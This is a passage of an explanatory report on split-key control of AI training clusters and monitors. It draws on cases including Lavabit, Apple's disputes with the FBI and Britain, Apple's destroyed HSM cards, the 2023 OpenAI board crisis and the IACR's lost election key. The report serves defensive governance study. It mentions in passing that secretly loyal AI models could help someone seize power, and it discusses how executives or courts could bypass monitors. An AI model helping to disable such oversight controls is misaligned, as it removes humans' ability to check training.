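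| 16 July | The district court issued a warrant for the encryption keys. Levison then let the FBI install its device, which was useless without them. |
| 1 August | The court rejected his objections and ordered him to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. |
| 2 August | He delivered 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. |
| 5 August | The court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until the FBI had the keys in a usable form. |
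| 7 August | He handed over the keys. He then closed Lavabit. |

Levison resisted for almost six weeks but gave in two days after the fines began. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, he later recalled that officials had served him with legal papers seven times in the first two weeks.

In April 2014 the appeals court upheld the penalties without deciding whether the surveillance law allowed the government to demand the keys, because Levison had not argued before the trial judge that it didn't. His only objection to giving up the keys under the first order was one sentence at a hearing where he had no lawyer, and the appeals court treated it as a statement of personal preference. An outside keyholder at an AI company would therefore need a lawyer before the first hearing. The company should set aside money for this in a fund that the chief executive does not control. A penalty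 of $5,000 a day is trivial for a large AI company, but it would cost a director who had to pay it herself about $150,000 a month.

Splitting Lavabit's keys among five employees would probably not have changed the outcome, because the judge could have ordered all five to cooperate. The judge might not have been able to compel a keyholder abroad, but he could have kept fining Lavabit until it found another way to comply, such as switching its servers to new keys. American courts generally do not punish people for failing to do the impossible, but they are less lenient when someone has deliberately made compliance impossible in order to defeat the court.

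### The order to write and sign software

In February 2016 the FBI had the work iPhone of an attacker in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. His employer, San Bernardino County, owned the phone and consented to the search. But the FBI could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after too many wrong attempts. The US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to disable the erasure, let agents submit passcodes electronically and remove any delay that the software added between attempts (*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, 2016). Apple could do this by supplying a software file, signed by Apple, that would run only on that phone.

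The FBI could not simply write the file itself, because iPhones reject system software that Apple has not signed. Apple was the only keyholder, and the court ordered it to write new software and sign it rather than hand over the key.

The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows federal courts to issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple replied publicly the same day in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). The company called the software "too dangerous to create" because the technique could be used again on other phones, and objected that the FBI was using an old statute to avoid asking Congress for new powers. Prosecutors answered that the file would not run on any other phone, since changing the identifier in it would invalidate Apple's signature. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors added that Apple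 could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred, and cited the Lavabit ruling.

No judge resolved the argument in this case. According to a case summary by Choi (2017), the government asked on 21 March to postpone the hearing because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported that it had succeeded. On 29 March the magistrate judge withdrew her order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot (Pym 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*).

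The government had said Apple's help was necessary. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) later criticised poor coordination within the FBI's technical division, where the head of one unit said nobody had asked him to help look for a solution. Keyholders facing an urgent demand to remove a control could reasonably ask what else the requester has tried.

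At an AI company, a similar order might require the infrastructure team to write a version of the gate that ignores missing monitors. The keyholders may never hear about it if that team can install the new version alone. Requiring a quorum for changes to the gate means the court or the company has to involve the keyholders, and each of them can ask to be heard before signing.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

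Apple's next large dispute of this kind began with a secret "technical capability notice", which the British government can use to require a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a customer's cloud storage on the customer's own devices. Apple never has those keys, so it cannot decrypt the data. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the government wanted Apple to keep the ability to decrypt this data.

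Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, summarising the Financial Times, says that Britain dropped its original demand, which also covered American customers, under US government pressure and then issued a second notice for British users only. Apple filed a complaint against the second notice in July 2026.

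For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The dispute was about secrecy, and the tribunal put further details in two other judgments that the public cannot read.

An order of this kind would be especially awkward for a split key, which relies on keyholders knowing what they sign. If the law forbids a company's executives to reveal the order to an outside auditor who is a keyholder, they cannot honestly explain why they want her signature. They may be tempted to give her a false reason or find a way to act without her signature. A company could ask lawyers in advance whether its keyholders would be entitled to see such an order. It could also adopt a rule that keyholders never sign a change if they are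 not allowed to know the reason for it, though a court might override the rule.

Apple's response also shows a limit of any technical lock, because a company under similar pressure could keep its keys perfectly secure and stop using the gate. Apple apparently preferred removing the protection openly to weakening it in secret. Customers at least knew about the change, but British users who wanted the feature still lost it.

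### Why Apple put the administrator cards in a blender

Apple made it much harder for anyone to force a change to another of its systems, which stores backups of customers' passwords so that someone who loses all her devices can recover them. A customer opens her backup with a short code, usually her phone's passcode. A computer could guess the code quickly if it had unlimited attempts, so Apple has HSMs check each attempt. The HSMs work in groups of five, a majority has to agree to each attempt, and they destroy the record after ten failures.

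Someone who could replace the HSMs' code could remove the limit of ten. New code must be signed using a quorum of administrator smartcards. Ivan Krstic, Apple's head of security engineering, said in a 2016 talk that three organisations within Apple kept the cards in separate safes. That would hinder a dishonest employee, but because all three organisations belonged to Apple, a single court order to the company, or an instruction from its chief executive, could in principle have applied to everyone needed for a quorum.

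Before a set of HSMs goes into service, Apple removes that possibility:

1. Representatives of all three organisations meet in a secure room and check the serial numbers on the cards and their sealed bags.
2. They attest that they were present when the cards were created, that nobody made any others, and that the bags have stayed sealed.
3. They put the cards through a blender.
4. They attest that the cards are destroyed, that nobody used them to sign any other code that the HSMs would accept, and that they know of no other way to change the code.

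According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, any attempt to alter the code now makes the HSMs delete their private key. Customers then lose the backups it protected and have to enrol again.

A rule that forbids a change works only while people obey it, and a court, a kidnapper or a chief executive can pressure them to break it. Once the cards are gone, threatening their former holders achieves nothing. Apple's leaders also gave up their own ability to reverse the decision, and a training control needs to bind executives in the same way.

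Destroying the cards in the blender prevents Apple from repairing a fault in the code. According to MacSurfer's report of the talk, any update requires new HSMs and a software update that directs customers' devices to them. Apple still signs the software on its phones, so someone could use this process to bypass the protection by ordering Apple to set up new HSMs with weaker rules and direct the phones to them. The attestations come from Apple's own employees, so an outsider has to take their word that no spare card exists.

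An AI company could copy the idea with the HSM proposed earlier, which decrypts the model weights only for approved jobs. It would destroy the administrator cards in front of the outside keyholders, so that nobody could then order the IT department to issue new cards.

A fault would do far more harm than it does at Apple, whose customers can make a new backup in minutes. If a bug made the code reject every approval after 31 December, or if three of the five keyholders lost their keys, the company would lose access to the weights unless it had a copy elsewhere, and an unprotected copy would let a chief executive bypass the gate. The HSM would also be unable to change its signature algorithm, a serious drawback when AI systems are finding weaknesses in cryptography.

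A less drastic option is fixed code that lets the HSM transfer its key to a replacement with corrected code once a year, if all five keyholders sign. People could still coerce the keyholders around that date, but there would be nothing to demand from them for the rest of the year. For model weights, this seems better than permanent code, provided that the company can tolerate a faulty rule for up to a year.

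### Kidnapped for cryptocurrency

Some attackers ignore the cryptography and hurt people. On 21 January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland and his partner from their home in central France. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes hardware devices that protect cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a cryptocurrency ransom from another co-founder, Éric Larchevêque. Police freed Balland the next day and then found his partner tied up in a vehicle. The kidnappers had received part of the ransom, but the authorities froze or seized most of it.

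Security specialists call these "wrench attacks", after a joke that hitting someone with a wrench is cheaper than breaking encryption. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), by Marilyne Ordekian and colleagues, draws on 10 interviews with victims and experts, 146 news articles and 37 online forums. The attackers ranged from organised criminals to friends and relatives, and expertise in digital security did not protect the victims. Many victims stayed silent because they feared another attack, so counts based on news reports are too low. The security firm CertiK counted 72 confirmed attacks worldwide in 2025, 75% more than the year before. France was the worst affected country.

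Seventy-two is a small number compared with the many millions of people who own cryptocurrency. It is also a poor guide to the risk for a director who holds a key to a training cluster, since criminals cannot sell a disabled monitor. A chief executive is very unlikely to hire kidnappers, but a foreign intelligence service might want the monitor disabled, as might someone trying to seize power with the help of a secretly loyal model.

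Balland's case also shows why a k-of-n rule gives less protection against violence than it appears to. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a kidnapper who takes one keyholder can force only that person's signature. But Balland's kidnappers did not need to extract a key from him, because they could hurt him and send the demand to a colleague. If a keyholder at an AI company were kidnapped, the others would be free to refuse, but they might well sign to save their colleague.

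### Secret holders, several countries and duress signals

Keeping the keyholders' names secret makes it harder for strangers to find them. It does not help against the chief executive, who almost certainly knows who they are, or against a government that can demand the list. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the keyholders are independent. For a training gate, where the main worry is pressure from inside the company, publishing the names but keeping home addresses private seems better.

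Keeping keyholders far apart has fewer drawbacks. Five keyholders in five cities are harder to seize on the same day than five at a board meeting. The company could forbid keyholders to bring their signing devices to meetings and require each of them to sign from a different place.

Placing keyholders in several countries is mainly a defence against courts. Suppose two keyholders live in the United States, two in Britain and one in Switzerland, under a 3-of-5 rule. No single country can force an approval or block one, because either would take control of three keyholders. Two cooperating governments could do both, and governments often cooperate. A keyholder who travels also comes within reach of other courts. Export or security rules may also stop foreign keyholders from seeing the code they are supposed to approve.

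The cluster is also subject to the courts of whatever country it is in. If it is in Texas, an American court can order the company to change the gate, even if the keyholders in Zurich object. Encrypting the weights would make such an order less effective, but only for existing models.

A duress signal lets a keyholder secretly report that someone is forcing her. Her device could have two PINs. The normal one produces a valid signature. The other appears to do the same but makes the gate refuse the job and sends an alarm. The alarm should go to an outside party, since the chief executive's staff may run the gate.

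An attacker who has read about the system will expect a second PIN and can threaten the keyholder until he sees the job start. A duress signal is therefore much more useful if no job starts immediately. During a 48-hour waiting period, he cannot tell whether the signature worked, and the police can look for her. Balland was free within about two days. The delay could prolong her captivity, so she should be able to decide whether to use the signal.

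The signal is close to useless against a court. A keyholder who pretends to comply with an order may commit contempt, and Levison's illegible printout did not satisfy the judge. She does better to refuse openly and appeal.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The clearest case of a government pressing an AI company to remove safeguards came in February 2026. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

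On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the safeguards, and to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could cut it off from military contractors. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the department would be treating Anthropic's model as essential to national security and the company as a danger to it. He refused to remove the safeguards. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation instead of invoking the act. Anthropic sued, and that spring two courts reached opposite decisions on whether to suspend the government's measures during the litigation.

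So the courts did not test whether the act can compel a company to change a model. The act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities, and require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use it to take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She says that a literal reading seems to allow this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

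The dispute concerned how the government could use a model, and no training gate was involved. The usual roles were also reversed, because the chief executive was defending the safeguards. With a split key, Amodei could also have answered that he was unable to remove a training control alone, even if he wanted to. That might make a chief executive less worth threatening. But the supply chain designation targeted the company's business, and such a threat puts pressure on every keyholder who works there or owns its shares.

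A chief executive could also welcome a government demand to remove a monitor. If she already wants it gone and her keyholders object, the demand gives her a respectable reason to ask them again, and she may know the officials well enough to suggest it. The keyholders should therefore ask to see the order, check that it requires the change, and find out whether the company has contested it.

### Is a lawful order abuse or oversight?

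One view is that a private quorum should not resist the law, because judges and elected governments answer to the public in ways that five keyholders do not. A company that makes itself unable to obey a court takes a decision away from everyone else. Obeying the law may also improve safety, as when a court orders a company to restore a monitor that its chief executive removed.

During the debate over encrypted phones, Matt Tait, a former analyst at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a vault like Apple's that would release a seized phone's key to investigators (*Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access*, 2016). He would split the key among several organisations, each of which would permanently log every request. He thought the main benefit of splitting was legal, since each additional organisation could examine the basis for an order and perhaps veto it.

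The opposing view is that a mechanism built for lawful orders will also be used for unlawful or unwise ones. Specter, Abelson and colleagues (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*, argued that Apple's vault was secure because Apple had given up its own access to it. They argued that a version for investigators would need a second set of keys, and that using those keys repeatedly would make theft, loss and misuse much more likely. Apple also sells phones in more than 100 countries, whose governments do not trust one another, and somebody would have to decide which demands to obey. Tait replied that this is a political question that engineers should not settle alone.

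The stakes are higher for training controls. Forethought's worst case includes loyal AI systems inside government, and a head of state who wants such systems could begin with a formal order. Secrecy would make that order harder to detect. The British notice reached a tribunal, yet for almost two years the public could not get official confirmation that it existed.

Both sides have a point, and the design of the gate can accommodate much of each. If any single keyholder can stop a training run but only a quorum can loosen a control, a court that wants a dangerous run halted needs one cooperative person, while a government that wants a monitor removed has to persuade or compel several, who may have separate lawyers and live in different countries. Keyholders should be willing to obey a final public order after an appeal, but they can reasonably refuse a demand made by telephone with a short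 deadline.

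## OpenAI's board in November 2023: formal authority under internal pressure

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, by a lawful vote that nobody had the authority to overturn. Within five days they gave up that decision, their most important, though no court had ordered them to and nobody had physically coerced them. Altman was coming back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. The directors held no signing keys, but keyholders who refuse a chief executive could come under the same kinds of pressure.

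### The vote and the five days after it

A nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. The members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could remove any director without notice. The independent directors held no shares in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing Altman's firing. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

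GeekWire pieced together much of what followed from court filings:

- Thursday 16 November. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day.
- Friday 17 November. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.
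- Saturday 18 November. Microsoft's lawyers drew up a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, with the papers ready to file on Monday. Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned.
- Sunday 19 November. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft (Microsoft (2023)).
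- Monday 20 November. Employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, and venture investors were exploring legal action, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too.
- Tuesday 21 November. Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text message. That night OpenAI announced his return, with a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

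The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature on the letter came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023)), but nobody disputes that most of the staff signed.

### Two accounts of the firing

Most of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner testified that the firing resulted from a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than from any single event (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the board had been built to resist investors but relied on the company's leaders for information, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology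 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also criticised how the directors had removed him. He said the firing felt like a betrayal, and that he came back because he cared about the mission, even though joining Microsoft would have made his life easier (California Insider).

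The directors' evidence had gaps. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One accusation concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review, but Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had been through one.

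WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety (OpenAI). In May 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). The verdict did not decide whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

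### Why the decision did not hold

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not make employees work for his successor. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but Toner said Murati would not explain her part to her team. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

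Microsoft had removed most of the risk of resigning. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*). Staying under the old board might have cost them more than leaving, because Altman's firing had put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

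Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, and one person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board the following March. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them (GeekWire). That was formally true, but the directors had little bargaining power by then. They still got an outside review, one of them stayed, and Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained after the review. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat (OpenAI), which it gave up in July 2024 (Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024)).

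### If the directors had held signing keys

If each of OpenAI's six directors had held a key to its training cluster, with four keys needed to approve a training run, the directors could have blocked a run by withholding enough keys. That would not have settled the quarrel over honesty or kept engineers from carrying out their threat to resign.

By Monday, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have supplied three signatures if nobody had cancelled Altman's and Brockman's keys. They would still have needed a fourth from D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner, so the gate would have held for another day. On Tuesday those three agreed to a new board, and that agreement would presumably have covered their keys.

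The 30-day wait suggested earlier for changes of keyholders might have helped more. Altman would have returned on 21 November, but the old keyholders would have kept their keys until 21 December, so he could not have used friendlier replacements to loosen a control before then. The pressure on the directors built up over one weekend, and it seems unlikely that 747 people would have kept threatening to resign over a monitor for a month. The delay would not have helped if the departing keyholders had agreed, as part of the settlement, to sign whatever he wanted.

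With keys, the directors could also have refused a single training run and explained what was wrong with it, which would have been milder than dismissing Altman. If GPT-4 Turbo had needed signatures from its safety reviewers, the directors could have checked for them instead of relying on Murati's account.

The gate would not have covered Microsoft's machines. On the day of the firing, Nadella said that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need". If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued their work in its data centres, and the directors would have held the keys to an unused cluster. A company that wants its gate to keep working after a walkout would have to write the same signing rules into its contracts with the firms that supply its computers.

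### What a refusal costs the keyholder

A chief executive can usually put pressure on one keyholder without a letter like the one 747 OpenAI employees signed. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on its training cluster, each idle day costs about $55 million. An outside director who holds a key and withholds her signature for a month can expect colleagues to blame her for a loss of $1.6 billion. If nothing goes wrong, she cannot prove that her refusal prevented anything.

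Pay makes this worse for insiders. If the head of safety is due to receive $10 million in shares over the next three years, she loses money when a delay lowers the company's value, and she may lose the shares altogether if she is dismissed. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares to lose, but Microsoft's offer still put pressure on them through the employees, who did have shares. Protecting keyholders from financial pressure is therefore only a partial remedy when the people around them are still exposed to it.

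The company can also change the group without dismissing anyone. It can let a difficult keyholder's term expire, merge her job into another or add new keyholders. Adding keyholders can weaken the scheme if the number of required signatures stays the same. Suppose each keyholder has a one-in-five chance of approving a bad request, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the request succeeds about 6% of the time. If the company adds four keyholders like them and still requires three signatures, the figure rises to 26%. If it requires five of the nine to sign, the figure falls to 2%.

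Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, made a related argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Each additional guard at a nuclear site is another person who might be a thief. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect others to be watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. The percentages above leave out the last two effects, so the real chance of a bad approval is probably higher.

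### Management override

Auditors have a name for the problem of a leader who goes around the controls: management override. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, treats it as a risk in every company, however honest the managers seem, because the people who run the controls can also tell others to ignore them. Auditors must therefore carry out three kinds of check in every audit. Each has a fairly close equivalent at a training gate:

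| What auditors check | Equivalent at a training gate |
|---|---|
| Manual entries and late adjustments in the accounts | Jobs that started through a break-glass route or outside the usual procedure |
| Estimates that consistently favour management | Alarm thresholds and compute limits that keep moving in the looser direction |
| Large transactions outside normal business, and the reasons for them | Training on rented machines, or through a subsidiary or partner |

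The fraud at WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows how executives can get employees to override controls even when those employees know it is wrong. In 2000 two mid-level accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, made false entries on their superiors' orders and then decided to resign. The finance chief persuaded them to stay until the company's difficulties had passed. They made more false entries, and both later pleaded guilty to fraud. Internal auditors uncovered the scheme in 2002. The finance chief asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to delay the work, but she took the matter to the board's audit committee.

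A chief executive could make the same appeal to a keyholder, asking her to sign just once because a competitor is about to release its model, and promising that the monitor will be back next week. The keyholder could agree to an exception that the gate ends automatically after seven days. A second request for the same exception would need a larger quorum. Like Cooper, the keyholder also needs someone to call who does not report to the chief executive.

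Matthew Bunn and Sagan collected cases of this sort in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which draws on nuclear security and other fields. They warn organisations not to assume that insiders will act alone or that staff follow security rules. In one of their cases, two Sikh bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, in 1984. Security officials had removed Sikh officers from her guard after she sent the army into the holiest Sikh temple. She ordered them back for a respectable reason, that she did not want to appear hostile to Sikhs, and nobody around her could refuse.

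A two-person rule protects against one dishonest person when the second is free to object, but two people who share a motive or a boss can satisfy it together. Bunn and Sagan also point out that people neglect security rules that interfere with the work their managers reward. A company that pays its head of safety a bonus for launching models on schedule should expect her to approve them.

### Signing without reading

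Keyholders may stop refusing requests even when nobody pressures them. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, became known for having signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, roughly one a minute, without checking the facts in them. The signatures were genuine, and courts accepted many of them until lawyers questioned him under oath.

Several checks in a row can fail in the same way. In August 2007, a US Air Force bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana because one crew after another had skipped inspections that would have revealed them. For about 36 hours, nobody noticed the warheads were missing.

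An AI company could test for this by occasionally sending its keyholders a request with a planted fault, such as a missing monitor. The gate would never run this request, even if the keyholders approved it. If three of the five sign it, the 3-of-5 rule is not working. An outside auditor should choose the faults and the dates, since managers could warn the keyholders. The auditor should also count how often each keyholder refuses a request. If a keyholder has approved 300 requests in a row, they may all have been good, but it would be worth asking her to explain the last few approvals.

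Directors have some legal reason to read what they approve. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and none had read the agreement. Delaware then allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. A director who signs launch authorisations without reading them is therefore more likely to be embarrassed than to pay damages.

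### Does a quorum only move power to whoever appoints it?

A sceptic can argue that splitting a key changes little, because whoever appoints the keyholders can choose people who will sign. If the chief executive appoints them, the chief executive still controls the key, though using it takes longer. If a board appoints them, whoever controls the board controls the key. If an outside body appoints them, the same problem applies to whoever chooses its members. In OpenAI's case, the directors had the formal power to appoint new directors, but Altman and Microsoft shaped the new board because the company could not function without them.

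Anthropic has addressed this problem more elaborately than any other AI company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a special class of shares. The trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it elected four of seven. The trust is designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company (Anthropic), and the trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms. The agreement that governs the trust is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

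The company's plans for a stock market listing add a counterweight. Only one of five classes of common stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders hold another class, which carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote when most of them agree and lets them elect three directors. When the trust chooses a director for one designated seat, or removes that director without cause, a board committee can also reject the decision and put it to an employee vote (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic上市在即*, a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report).

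That single seat matters because the founders elect three of the seven directors, and one more would make a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees might vote against the founders, but OpenAI's employees, who also owned shares, sided almost unanimously with their chief executive.

Capturing a quorum of keyholders takes time and leaves evidence, and a company can make it slower and easier to detect. Suppose a quorum is three of five keyholders, who serve staggered five-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year. A chief executive who controls every new appointment but starts with no allies needs three years to gain three signatures. If all five serve one-year terms that end together, she needs at most a year. If an outside body fills the seats, she must first win over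 that body.

Public notice of a keyholder's removal helps if it comes beforehand and includes the keyholder's own explanation. OpenAI's directors gave the public one sentence of reasons in 2023, and some of the detail emerged only in testimony years later. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation (GeekWire). A company could promise to announce every removal 30 days ahead and to exempt the keyholder from her confidentiality agreement so that she could describe the request she had refused.

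No arrangement removes the power to appoint keyholders, but staggered terms and notice requirements can delay its use. A chief executive who wants a monitor switched off this week gains nothing from a keyholder she can appoint next year. These measures do much less against someone patient, or against founders who chose the structure and can amend it.

### Can a board bind its successors?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose law puts a company's board in charge of its affairs unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors have to use their own judgement on the company's behalf, so even if a board passes a resolution forbidding future boards to change a training control, the next board can usually repeal it by majority vote.

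The closest precedent is *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro*, a case about a takeover defence. In 1998 Quickturn was trying to fend off a buyer who wanted to replace its directors. Its board adopted a rule that would have barred any new board, for six months, from removing the company's main defence if doing so would help the buyer. Delaware's supreme court struck the rule down because it deprived newly elected directors of part of their legal authority. A board that gave departing directors the only keys to the cluster for six months might face the same objection.

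The court left open the option of using the charter, which shareholders have to approve. It could require an outside keyholder's consent before the company loosens certain controls. Amending the charter takes another vote of the board and shareholders, so the protection is strong where shares are widely held but weak where a few founders have most of the votes. Since 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to promise its shareholders by contract not to take certain actions without another person's approval. A large investor who cared about the monitor could insist on such a promise and sue if the company broke it.

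Directors' duties can also support a refusal. In an ordinary company, courts seldom second-guess directors who decide in good faith and on adequate information, even if the decision costs money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public purpose against profit. A nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission.

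OpenAI's directors could make that argument, but it persuaded almost nobody inside the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about her legal duty, but the employees quoted her remark in their letter as a reason for the board to resign.

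## Choosing holders and thresholds: the lost IACR key and a worked design

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, lost the result of its own election because decrypting it required every keyholder. Members voted for seven posts through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to help decrypt the totals. After a month of voting, the IACR announced that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" his private key. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the statement. According to DIGIT, the public election page showed that two trustees had uploaded their decryption material and one had not.

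Nobody could compute the result, so the IACR voided the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned from that role. The IACR lowered its threshold to two of three and promised a defined procedure for looking after keys, as heise online's *WTF* reports.

### What the lower threshold costs

The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing the key. All three keep theirs with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so a 3-of-3 rule fails 14.3% of the time. A 2-of-3 rule fails only if at least two lose their keys:

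3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

But a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees can now do what the old rule was meant to prevent. If each trustee also has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the risk of a successful conspiracy rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%.

The IACR could have avoided this trade-off by adding keyholders. A scheme that must survive *a* lost keys and *b* colluding keyholders needs at least *a* + *b* + 1 keyholders and a threshold of *b* + 1. To survive one lost key and two colluders, the IACR needed a 3-of-4 rule, which on the same assumption fails 1.4% of the time. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which survives two lost keys and two colluders and fails about 0.1% of the time.

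Fear of a lockout can also lead an organisation to undo the split in private. *REACTIVE*, a study of trustees in electronic elections by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, points out that when a volunteer trustee loses a key, people tend to blame the organiser and the technology supplier more than the trustee. Both therefore have a reason to keep copies of every key. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the election administrator controlled the safes that held both the trustees' devices and thumb drives containing copies of the keys.

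A training gate that uses multisignature doesn't need such copies. The IACR couldn't open ballots that members had already encrypted without the lost key, whereas a signing key is needed only for future requests. If a director loses her signing device, the remaining keyholders can approve a new public key for her. Keys that decrypt model weights need spare shares from the start because, like the IACR's key, they unlock data that is already encrypted.

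### Seven keyholders at an AI company

Suppose an AI company gives keys to three directors, two members of its safety staff and two outside organisations. The chief executive has no key. The simplest rule would be 4-of-7, under which any four keyholders can act.

There are 35 ways to choose four people from seven. Five of those groups are drawn entirely from the five insiders. Another five contain no safety employee, and thirteen contain fewer than two directors. The remaining twelve each have two directors, one safety employee and one outsider. The company could adopt a "mixed rule", an access structure in which only those twelve groups, or larger groups that include one of them, count as a quorum.

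The mixed rule is harder to satisfy for honest people as well as dishonest ones. If each keyholder is available 95% of the time, the chance of finding a quorum is 98.8%. This is the product of the chances of finding at least two of three directors (99.275%), at least one of two safety employees (99.75%) and at least one of two outsiders (99.75%).

The same method gives the risk of capture, in which someone improperly obtains enough signatures through deceit, threats, money or control of the devices. For each keyholder the chief executive does not already control, the table assumes a 5% chance that their signature is obtained this way.

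| | 4-of-7 | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a quorum is available | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| Risk of capture, if every keyholder is independent | 0.019% | 0.007% |
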